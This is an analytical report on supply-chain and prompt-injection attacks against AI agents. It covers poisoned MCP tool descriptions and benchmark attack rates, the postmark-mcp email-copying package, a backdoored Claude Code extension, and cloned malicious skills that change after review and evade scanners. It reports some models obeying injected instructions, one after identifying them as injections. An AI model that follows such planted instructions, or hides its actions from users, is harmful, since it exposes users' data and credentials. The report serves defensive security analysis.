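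For the contextual instructions, the researchers varied what the agent knew about company policy. With no policy, the models carried out between 41% and 79% of the instructions, though not all of these were clearly mistakes. Explicitly forbidding the action in the system prompt is a fairer test. Averaged over three models, the rate fell from 46.8% with no policy to 26.1% with a prohibition. When the system prompt explicitly allowed the action, the rate was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no policy. The models became more cautious when someone mentioned security, but they were poor at telling permission from prohibition.

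The attacker could undo most of a prohibition's benefit by also adding a sentence to the skill's short description, which the agent reads at startup. This raised the success rate under a prohibition from 26.1% to 43.7%. Hiding the harmful step in a script also helped the attacker, because models often ran scripts without reading them. Schmotz and colleagues write that scripts raised the success rate by over 30 percentage points, but their table shows increases of 18 points for contextual instructions and 9 for obvious ones.

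### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang, Zhang and Li and their colleagues all conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack. The argument is that a poisoned description is an instruction, and better models are better at following instructions. The Qwen3 results from MCPTox allow a fairly clean test, because the models come from one family and the researchers could turn reasoning on and off:

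| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Size had no consistent effect. The 14b model was less vulnerable than the 8b model whether reasoning was on or off, and the 235b model was less vulnerable than the 32b one. Wang and colleagues support their claim that larger models are more vulnerable by comparing the 32b model with the 8b one, which leaves out both exceptions. Comparisons between companies don't support the claim either, since the small Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini were about twice as vulnerable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

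There is also a problem with what these tests count as resistance. To fall for an implicit attack, a model has to notice a rule in one description, connect it to the user's request and write a valid call to a different tool. A model that can't manage this will look safe, but it may not be able to do the user's work either. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how many of the users' tasks each model completed while under attack, and combined the two results:

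net resilient performance = tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, 19.7%, but completed only 34.1% of the tasks. Its score is 0.341 × 0.803, or about 27%. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 37.2% and completed 84.3% of the tasks, which gives the best score, 53%.

Across the ten models, those that completed more tasks also tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.8. Some of this may be because weak models use tools badly. GPT-5 is the main exception, and it shows that a model can be good at using tools without being unusually easy to attack. It completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, the most vulnerable model, but its attack success rate was little more than half as high.

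### Models of 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). In July 2026, the researchers tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 configurations, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven configurations used frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and the twelfth called the models directly. The tools really ran, and the researchers' server recorded any requests that reached it. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

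| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Among these models, the more capable ones are not consistently more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models are both more capable and far more resistant than its older ones. But Mistral Large 3 is twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2, and also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much each developer invests in safety training, though they did not test this.

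Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused 223 of the 530 attacks (42%) and pointed to the poisoned description, while no model in MCPTox had refused even 3%. Sonnet 5 fell for ten attacks, and in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

The July results have some weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% in this study and 70.9% in MCPTox, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check whether the models could complete the same tasks without an attack, so R1's rate may be low partly because it used the tools badly. They also count an attack as successful if the model sends the right call to the attacker's own tool, which MCPTox would count as a failed attack. They confirmed that a secret reached their server in only 12.1% of the successes. All 45 attacks build on published techniques, which may have been in newer models'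 training data.

Fable 5's figure also depends on how one counts blocked requests. In two frameworks, the provider's filter often stopped the request before the model produced anything, and the figure excludes those cases. The rate stays at 0.4% if they count as resisted, and would rise to 13.5% in the unrealistic worst case where all of them count as successful attacks.

Huang and colleagues argued that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Shaikh and Montaruli found nearly the reverse for frameworks. None of the 12 configurations checked tool descriptions, and in nine of them attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Both results can be right, because finished products such as Claude Code add permission rules and approval dialogs that a framework leaves to the developer. One framework, Pydantic AI, had a lower rate of 16.6% because it refuses to load two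 tools with the same name, which happened to block the 14 attacks that copied a real tool's name exactly. The look-alike names in MCP Security Bench would get past this rule because they add a suffix to the real name.

The researchers reported their findings to four organizations that maintain such software, and all four rejected the reports. LangChain replied that its library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. For now, an agent built on one of these frameworks relies mostly on its model to resist poisoned descriptions, unless the developer adds a separate defense such as TRUSTDESC or CaMeL.

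Developers' own tests suggest that resistance is still improving. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that hidden instructions in emails, web pages, files and tool responses worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of OpenAI's test attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, reports a rate of 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI both trained and tested Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

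These figures are not success rates for poisoned tool descriptions, which developers can't simply train a model to ignore. In MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 followed only 0.3% of the false user messages in tool outputs but obeyed 48.9% of the commands in tool descriptions.

Low average rates also give less protection than they might seem to, because the outcomes are largely repeatable. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result. An attacker who finds a description that works on a given model can expect it to keep working on that model for every user who installs the tool.

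## postmark-mcp: an email tool that copied out its users' messages

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email and secretly sent a copy of each message to its publisher. One line of the tool's code did the copying. The model never sees that code, so the attack differs from Invariant's calculator and the attacks in MCPTox, which work through text that the model reads.

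### A copy under the official name

Postmark, which ActiveCampaign owns, delivers email for other companies' software. It had released the code for an experimental MCP server on GitHub but had not published the server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so anyone could take the name postmark-mcp there. On September 15, an npm user called phanpak published a copy of Postmark's code under that name. According to The Hacker News (2025), the same user maintained 31 other packages.

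The package looked genuine because nearly all of its code was copied from Postmark's official server. Its author field named Jabal Torres, and a year later a person of that name signed Postmark's article about the server. npm does not verify the author field, and the name probably came with the copied code, so it is not evidence of who published the package.

Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer with a real name and a record of legitimate projects, and wonders whether an honest developer had turned malicious. The evidence points to the publisher, although an outsider could have taken over the account. The stolen mail went to a domain that seemed to be another of the publisher's side projects. When Koi asked for an explanation, the publisher did not reply and deleted the package.

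Koi and Postmark both describe an attacker who built trust over 15 clean versions before adding the harmful line in version 1.0.16. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to September 15 and the last version, 1.0.18, to September 17. The clean period therefore lasted about two days, much shorter than the months for which Koi says such tools can stay legitimate. The package was gone from npm by September 25, so it was malicious for most of the time it was available, and many users probably never had a clean version. For them it was not a rug pull, and pinning the version they first installed would have kept the harmful line in place.

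### One email, step by step

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18, which makes it possible to follow a message through the tool:

1. The host starts the server and shows the model four tools. The one called sendEmail has eight inputs, including the recipient, the subject and the body. None of them is for a blind copy, which is a copy that the other recipients can't see.
2. The user asks the agent to send a contract to a client, and the model writes a correct call.
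3. If the host asks for approval, the user sees the right recipient and the right text.
4. The tool's code assembles the message and adds the publisher's address as a blind-copy recipient. The address is fixed in the code and does not depend on anything the model wrote.
5. The code passes the message to Postmark with the user's own access key, and Postmark delivers it to both addresses.
6. The tool returns a success message with the client's address, the subject and a message number. The model tells the user that the email has gone out, which is true.

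A second tool, which sends email from a template, does not contain the added line. So Koi's statement that the package copied every email is too broad, at least for this version. Koi's examples of stolen mail include password resets and invoices, but companies often send these from templates, so some of them may not have been copied.

The fifth step also limits what network controls could do. Postmark's servers delivered the copy, so the user's machine never contacted the publisher's domain. Snyk advised users to block outgoing connections to that domain, but this would not have stopped the theft on a machine that still ran the tool. A sandbox that let the tool contact only Postmark would not have stopped it either.

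### Why this was not a poisoned description

Some accounts describe the incident as if the package had given the model an instruction. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the new line "told agents" to blind-copy the publisher. Koi correctly explains that the model can't detect the extra recipient, but confuses the matter by also describing an assistant that obeys a tool's instruction to copy everything to a strange address.

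Snyk calls the incident a code backdoor, distinct from attacks on prompts and context, and the code supports this. The sendEmail tool has no description, and the model receives its name and a short, accurate note on each input. A script that called the same function without a model would have sent the same blind copy.

| | Invariant's calculator | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part | The description | The code |
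| What carries out the theft | The model, using the host's file access | The tool, using the user's Postmark key |
| What the transcript contains | Two opened files and a strange input | An ordinary call and a true reply |
| What a code reviewer finds | Harmless addition and an unused input | A stranger's email address |
| Can the model prevent it? | Yes, by ignoring the instruction | No |

Training a model to resist prompt injection gives no protection against postmark-mcp. A model that resisted all of MCPTox's attacks would have sent the same emails, because the user wanted them sent. Scanning tool descriptions doesn't help either. Snyk used the incident to recommend its scanner MCP-Scan, which looks for tool poisoning among other risks, but postmark-mcp contained no poisoned text.

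A model could still have helped by reviewing the package before installation, since the publisher's address was in the code in plain text. Comparing the package with Postmark's public code would also have exposed the line containing it. Either check has to cover every new version, since a review of 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong.

### Downloads, victims and cleanup

The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, and Koi a rate of about 1,500 a week. The two figures fit together, because the package was on npm for no more than ten days. Koi then estimated the damage by assuming that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, that each of these belonged to a separate organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

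1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organizations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the 1,500 downloads were counted. Koi calls the rest of the estimate a guess, and it could easily be too high. The downloads include the clean versions, and one user may download a package many times. Mirrors and security scanners also fetch new packages automatically, so the many versions this publisher released in three days may have inflated the count. Postmark didn't say how many victims there were, and neither Koi, Snyk nor Postmark named an affected organization. Postmark could presumably make a better estimate than anyone else, since every copied message passed through its servers.

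Koi found the package quickly, within about eight days of the harmful release, using an automated system that flags changes in a package's behavior between versions. Koi sells that system and did not report how often it raises false alarms.

The publisher's deletion of the package stopped new installations, but existing ones went on copying mail, so users had to remove the package themselves. Postmark told them to check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Snyk also advised replacing the Postmark access key. The published code could read that key but does not send it to the publisher. On September 26, OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, added an entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which security software can use to recognize copies that remain installed.

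Postmark now publishes its server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp. The part before the slash is a scope, and only the scope's owner can publish under it. This gives careful users a name they can trust, but it doesn't stop a stranger from registering the same name without the scope. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an example from June 2026, in which a package called mcp-server-postgres imitated an official database server that had a scoped name. Its code ran during installation and sent out details of the machine, so a user could be harmed before any agent saw the tool.

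### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On October 29, 2026, an attacker used the well-known Claude Code name to distribute a backdoor. For about 11 hours, Cursor's extension marketplace served a backdoored version of the official extension (an add-on program) that makes Anthropic's Claude Code available inside code editors. Cursor's *Security notice* put the number of affected users at 5,000 at most. That limit is based on requests to the marketplace, so it is firmer than Koi's estimate for postmark-mcp, but it too counts people who may have received the file rather than confirmed break-ins.

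OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes 66 lines of malicious code placed in front of the normal extension. The editor ran them as soon as it loaded the extension, even if the user never started a conversation with Claude. They did three things:

- They surveyed the machine. The code collected the user's name, the computer's name, the email address set in the version-control program Git, and the names of up to 40 environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep keys. It picked variables with words such as "token" or "secret" in their names but did not send their values.
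- They tried to open a way in. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine through SSH, tried to switch on the machine's SSH service, and opened a tunnel to the attacker's server. Because the victim's machine made the connection, a firewall that blocks incoming connections would not necessarily stop it.
- They tried to stay. Separate scripts reopened the tunnel about once a minute and kept running after the user removed the extension.

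The second step mostly failed. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, traced the failure on Macs to a mistake in the attacker's code. The code checked whether remote login was off, but ordinary users aren't allowed to check this. The Mac returned an error message instead of "Off", so the code skipped the command to turn remote login on. On Windows, the corresponding command needed a program that Windows doesn't normally have.

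Cursor concluded that this step would fail except in highly unusual cases where someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. Hall's analysis suggests a wider exception, because the attack needed no further step on a Mac where the user had already enabled remote login. Developers do enable it, so Cursor's wording is somewhat too reassuring. Cursor told affected users to remove the attacker's key and scripts, replace any credentials the machine could reach, and consider rebuilding the machine. It also had the attacker's server taken offline.

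Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* corrected early reports about where the extension came from. It reported that the attacker had used a stolen credential to place the files directly in the cache from which Cursor served extensions, and that Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never had the malware. Two weeks earlier, OpenSourceMalware had written that the attacker published the extension to Open VSX, and had raised the possibility that someone had compromised an Anthropic employee's account. It also cautioned that it had not established the origin of the files it examined. Cursor's account is more credible because Cursor could examine its own systems and accepted much of the blame.

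Checking the publisher would have protected users against postmark-mcp, but it does not protect them against this route. A user who checked that the extension came from Anthropic would have found the right name and publisher, even though Anthropic's account was never involved and the official copy was clean. To detect the difference, the user's editor would have had to compare the file with a fingerprint from a source other than Cursor's cache.

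### What agents added

Both attacks would have worked much the same way without a language model. Attackers were adding malicious code to popular packages, imitating trusted names and tampering with distribution systems long before agents existed. Hall notes that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user, so it has immediate access to local files, source code and developer tools. This is true of any extension, even one that changes the editor's colors. The backdoor did not use Claude's permissions or give Claude any instructions.

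Koi argues that MCP servers such as postmark-mcp differ from regular packages because an assistant uses them hundreds of times without stopping to wonder whether something is wrong. Snyk points out that an automated agent may send a large number of messages that no person looks at, and this autonomy increased how much the publisher could steal. But it made little difference to whether the user would notice, because a person who sent each email by hand through the same package would not have seen the blind copy either.

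Agents played a larger part in how the attacker got into Cursor. By Cursor's account, the break-in began with an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, which Cursor kept as training data. Such records can include whatever an agent read or typed while working, and a few contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used those passwords and keys to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, and eventually the marketplace. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the exposed records.

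## Agent skill marketplaces: a planted test skill and a family of cloned ones

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a test that used a skill with no harmful code in its own files. The harmful version of postmark-mcp, by contrast, contained a line that copied the mail, which anyone reading the code could have found. AIR's skill sent agents to a web page for instructions, and AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks. The Hacker News (2026) reported AIR's claim that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

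### The AIR test, step by step

The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page for a brand after a short interview with the user. It relied on Google Stitch, a real design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the test from AIR's report and from the records on GitHub:

1. AIR wrote the skill. Its instructions told the agent to read Stitch's documentation first, treat it as the final authority, install whatever was missing, and not bother the user with the details.
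2. At the end of the file, AIR gave the address of the documentation. The address included the name "Stitch" but belonged to AIR, not Google.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, which accepted it. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, puts the collection at 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram.
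4. AIR ran the skill through several scanners, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, and all of them rated it safe.
5. AIR replaced the content of the page. Agents that followed the skill now read the new instructions, which collected the user's email address and did nothing else.

Hoppe points out that the instructions in the first step are good practice for a new tool whose documentation changes often. A legitimate skill could contain all of them. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to look up where Google hosts Stitch.

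The test works because a scanner reads the skill's files once, before publication, while the agent also reads whatever the linked page contains when it uses the skill, perhaps months later. The approved text stayed the same, unlike in an ordinary rug pull, so pinning the skill to its reviewed version would not have helped. Opening the link during review would not have helped either if the page was still harmless.

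Some of this is public record, including the submission, the review and the skill file, all of which Hoppe could read. The skill file was still in the collection on September 23, three months after AIR's report. If AIR lets its web address lapse, the next owner of the address will control what those agents read.

AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000, the corporate accounts and the scanner results. Others can rerun a scanner on the file, but only AIR has its server's logs. AIR sells security products, so it benefits from reporting a large number. The word "reached" is also imprecise, because an agent can have the skill installed without ever opening the linked page.

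### The cloned Paperclip skills

Real attackers used a similar delay the next month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign against users of two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The main part of it ran on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel:

- On July 2, the attacker created a GitHub organization with a name close to Paperclip's and uploaded a full copy of Paperclip's code, including its skills.
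- By July 5, skills.sh was showing installs of the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals.
- On July 11, the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The family reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list the same day.
- On August 2, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and the code, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The main skill files still described ordinary Paperclip tasks and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started. The guide contained a command that downloaded a program, ran it and then deleted it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program checked 127 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys, and sent what it found to the attacker. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the genuine package.

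Skills load in stages, and the attacker used this to keep the command out of the files that an agent or reviewer opens first. Some skills contained no harmful command and only referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide.

*Context Matters* explains that the skills.sh marketplace lists skills but does not store them, so users download the files from GitHub. The attacker could therefore change those files without submitting anything to skills.sh, and the listings kept the installs they had gained while the skills were clean.

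In July, the same attacker uploaded two packages with a similar credential stealer to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, whereas the skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious. One likely reason for the difference is that many firms automatically check new PyPI packages, while few were yet checking skills for changes.

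### Why 1.7 million downloads are not 1.7 million victims

By August 2, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that number under a headline about "victims" but explains that the installs are not unique users. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* makes the same distinction. Zenity does not know how many people the attack harmed.

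The total of 1.7 million adds up the installs of several skills, which people seem to have installed together. On July 11, the leading skill had about 7,800 installs and six skills had 46,600 in total, an average of almost 7,800 each. Later, individual skills had about 300,000 installs each, and six times that is 1.8 million. If most users installed the whole family at once, it was installed closer to 300,000 times than 1.7 million.

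Even 300,000 would overstate the number of people, because it includes repeat and automated installs, as the postmark-mcp downloads did. The attacker could also have inflated the count, since skills.sh relies on reports from its installation software, but Zenity gives no evidence that this happened.

Installing a skill didn't necessarily lead to a theft either. Some users installed the skills before July 11 and may never have updated them. Others already had Paperclip running, so their agents had no reason to open the setup guide. On July 30 the attacker added a second trigger, which ran the malicious program automatically whenever someone installed the copied version of Paperclip, but installing a skill alone didn't activate it.

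As with postmark-mcp, copies remained on users' machines after the listings were gone. Zenity advised anyone whose machine had run the program to treat both the agent and its host as compromised. According to TechRadar, the researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

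Attackers had targeted ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, since the start of the year. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counts 28 malicious skills from January 27 to 29 and a second group of 386 from January 31 to February 2. The skills were disguised as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading, and all used the same control server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) counts more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub over almost the same days. The two reports' counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

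Many of these skills were designed to deceive the user as well as the agent. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" that was malware. Trend Micro, a security company, identified one of these programs as a new variant of Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent. It took files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, along with passwords from Apple's keychain and the password manager KeePass.

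Other attackers used a trusted name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill called "clawhub" that posed as the registry's official tool. It disappeared from the registry on February 3, but a variant called "clawdhub1" was still available and had nearly 100 installations. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a related problem, in which someone registers a publisher name, or scope, that users would take for a trusted company's. Postmark's owner controls the Postmark scope on npm, but a scope that a stranger has claimed first makes a false name more credible.

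### How many skills are malicious?

Early counts found a much higher share of malicious skills on ClawHub than larger scans do. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and later raised the number to 824 as the registry grew. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the first few weeks. Koi and Bitdefender were both looking at a small registry during a wave of attacks.

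The most careful of these is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. A search for suspicious patterns, with a language model to read the instructions, left 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake credentials and recorded its file access and network traffic. 762 did something suspicious.
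3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills.

A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills, using a template to imitate different brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The 0.16% share is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that rate held for all 4,130, it would add about 78 skills and raise the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code or instructions that never activated during the 60-second sandbox test, so the test could not show what they would do.

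Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on May 31. They used the registry's own automated verdicts, not human judgments. Merely risky skills were far more common than malicious ones in both studies:

| Scan | Skills | Method | Malicious | Suspicious or risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Patterns, sandbox and human review | 0.16% | 4.4% |
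| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict | 0.3% | 37.8% |

The malicious share on ClawHub is low partly because of earlier cleanup, since the data leave out skills that were no longer public. ClawHub's "malicious" label also covers more than malware. The registry applied it to a browser skill that openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, even though such a skill may not harm the person who installs it.

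Other studies counted flaws without establishing intent. An earlier scan of 31,132 skills, which shared some researchers with the 98,380-skill study, found risky patterns in 26.1%. Snyk reported critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984 skills and less serious ones in 36.8%. These flaws include honest mistakes, such as leaving a password in a published file.

*Context Matters* tested whether flagged skills still look suspicious when checked against the projects they belong to. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a third site, SkillsDirectory. The researchers took 2,887 cases from outside ClawHub that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based one had flagged as serious, and had a language model compare each skill with the surrounding documentation and code. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. Two people checked 18 of the flagged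 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless.

This is good evidence that most alerts are false, but it is a poor way to catch a careful attacker. The malicious Paperclip skills were inside a complete copy of a real project, so they would have closely matched the code and documentation around them.

### Two kinds of scanner error

A scanner can miss a malicious skill or flag a harmless one, and a scanner that rarely makes one of these errors may still often make the other. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their company's agents used or might install. They read all 276 serious alerts it raised and found that 269 were false, many triggered by documentation or by skills that quoted an attack to warn against it. The other seven identified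 real but known risks, and none identified a malicious skill.

They also planted ten malicious skills, and SkillSpector blocked nine under their rule, which was to block anything with a serious alert. That rule would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. Under SkillSpector's default rule, four of the ten planted skills would have passed.

Ten examples that the testers wrote themselves are too few to establish a detection rate. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from public collections and ran three scanners on them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

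| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | Alfred and Bob | 90% | 38% |
| SkillSpector | Wang and colleagues | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Cisco | Wang and colleagues | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Cisco | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Scanner with sandbox | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8% |

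Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% of malicious skills in one test and 91% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from how the tests were set up. Wang and colleagues counted only the scanner's high and critical alerts, while Truong-Le and colleagues used a separate set of skills to choose how many alerts counted as a detection. Changing the threshold mostly trades missed malicious skills for false alarms, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues also gave each scanner only the main instruction file, without the scripts and secondary documents, so a scanner tested this way would not have received the Paperclip setup guide. They also turned off SkillSpector's language model, as Alfred and Bob had done.

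The system in the last row of the table, from Truong-Le and colleagues, is the exception. An agent tried each skill in a sandbox that blocked dangerous actions and recorded the attempts. A language model then judged the skill from its text, a pattern search and the record of the run. This system flagged only 5 of the 60 harmless skills, while Cisco's scanner with its own language model caught the same share of malicious skills but flagged 40 of the harmless ones. But a single run can miss behavior that needs a particular trigger, and it can't detect later changes to a linked page.

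Even these results would be hard to use across a whole registry. Take 100,000 skills, of which 0.3% are malicious, and a scanner that catches 85% of those and flags 8.3% of the rest:

300 × 0.85 = 255 correct alerts

99,700 × 0.083 ≈ 8,300 false alerts

Only about 3% of the alerts would concern a malicious skill. A person would have to review the rest, or the registry would have to block thousands of honest developers.

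*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports one much better result, for Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard on 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills. With the strongest language models, the scanner scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alerts that are correct. It missed nearly all of MCP-ITP's poisoned tool descriptions when it ran on a small model, so the choice of model may matter a great deal. But Tencent helped build both the scanner and the benchmark, and scores can fall sharply on unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that flagged 9.4% of harmless skills from sources it had seen in training and 62.4% of those from new sources.

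### What the marketplaces changed

After the attacks of early 2026, marketplaces began to scan skills automatically and show users the results. By March, ClawHub scanned skills with VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and with a language model. Skills.sh showed results from three outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory checked skills against more than 50 fixed rules. The scanners on skills.sh did not prevent the Paperclip campaign four months later.

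By the end of May, ClawHub had a fuller review process, which runs three scanners on each skill: VirusTotal, a search for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on the scan results and information about the publisher.

The three scanners rarely all flag the same skill. Koc and colleagues found that 52.8% of skills had an alert from at least one scanner, but only 0.69% had alerts from all three. SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean and just 6.8% of those that ClawHub rated malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones. The researchers, who include NVIDIA staff, explain that SkillSpector mainly looks for broad permissions and undisclosed behavior, not known malware. For instance, it gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies the user's meeting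 notes to local files, but ClawHub rated the skill clean because the skill discloses this.

These percentages measure agreement with ClawHub's verdict, which depends partly on the scanners. In a more independent check by Xiong and Zhang, two people with experience in software security judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanner results, and marked those that deserved human review. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills they marked, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern search 22%. The reviewers also marked 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Needing review is a much lower bar than being malicious. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 older skills, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

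ClawHub has become harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Xiong and Zhang report that the site stopped showing users' comments and that its public archive of skill files became inaccessible during their study. Researchers can no longer use that archive to compare a skill with its earlier versions.

ClawHub stores the skills it offers, so an attacker cannot change a listed skill by editing a GitHub folder. *Context Matters* recommends that skills.sh and SkillsDirectory do the same. ClawHub's developers have also proposed signing skills after review, so that a host could check that the files it receives are the ones the registry approved. Together, these measures would have exposed the July 11 change to the Paperclip skills, but not the change to AIR's web page.

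## Plugin4Shell: when fixing a reviewed version fails

Several of the attacks described so far, including the one through the copied Paperclip skills, relied on changing a tool after it had been approved. The natural defense is pinning, in which someone reviews one exact version of a tool and the host installs only that version from then on. In September 2026, AIR, the firm behind the brand-landingpage test, disclosed that four popular coding agents did not check whether they had received the version they had pinned. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

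### What a pin guarantees

Developers pin tools with version numbers, commit hashes and lockfiles, often in combination.

- A *version number*, such as 1.0.15, is a label that the publisher gives to a release. The npm and PyPI registries don't let a publisher replace the files of a version that is already out. In a code repository, the owner can usually move a label to different code. A branch name such as "main" is not a pin at all, because it refers to whatever code is newest. Red Hat (2026) warns that automated builds which refer to outside code by branch will run whatever is on that branch at the time.
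- A *commit hash* is a fingerprint of one saved state of a repository. Git calculates it from the saved files and their history and writes it as 40 characters. The hash covers the files in the repository but not the outside packages that the tool downloads when someone installs it.
- A *lockfile* lists those packages, along with the packages that they need in turn, and gives an exact version and usually a hash for each. It guarantees the same set of packages on every installation, provided the installer reads it.

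Each of these depends on the installer. A commit hash reveals a substitution only if the installer checks that the commit it received matches the pin.

### The missing check

A plugin is a package of add-ons for an agent. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard for plugins, published in August with Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Under this standard, one plugin can contain both skills and MCP servers. For example, a plugin might combine written instructions for releasing new software with the tools for doing it. Plugins run with the same access as the employee who uses the agent.

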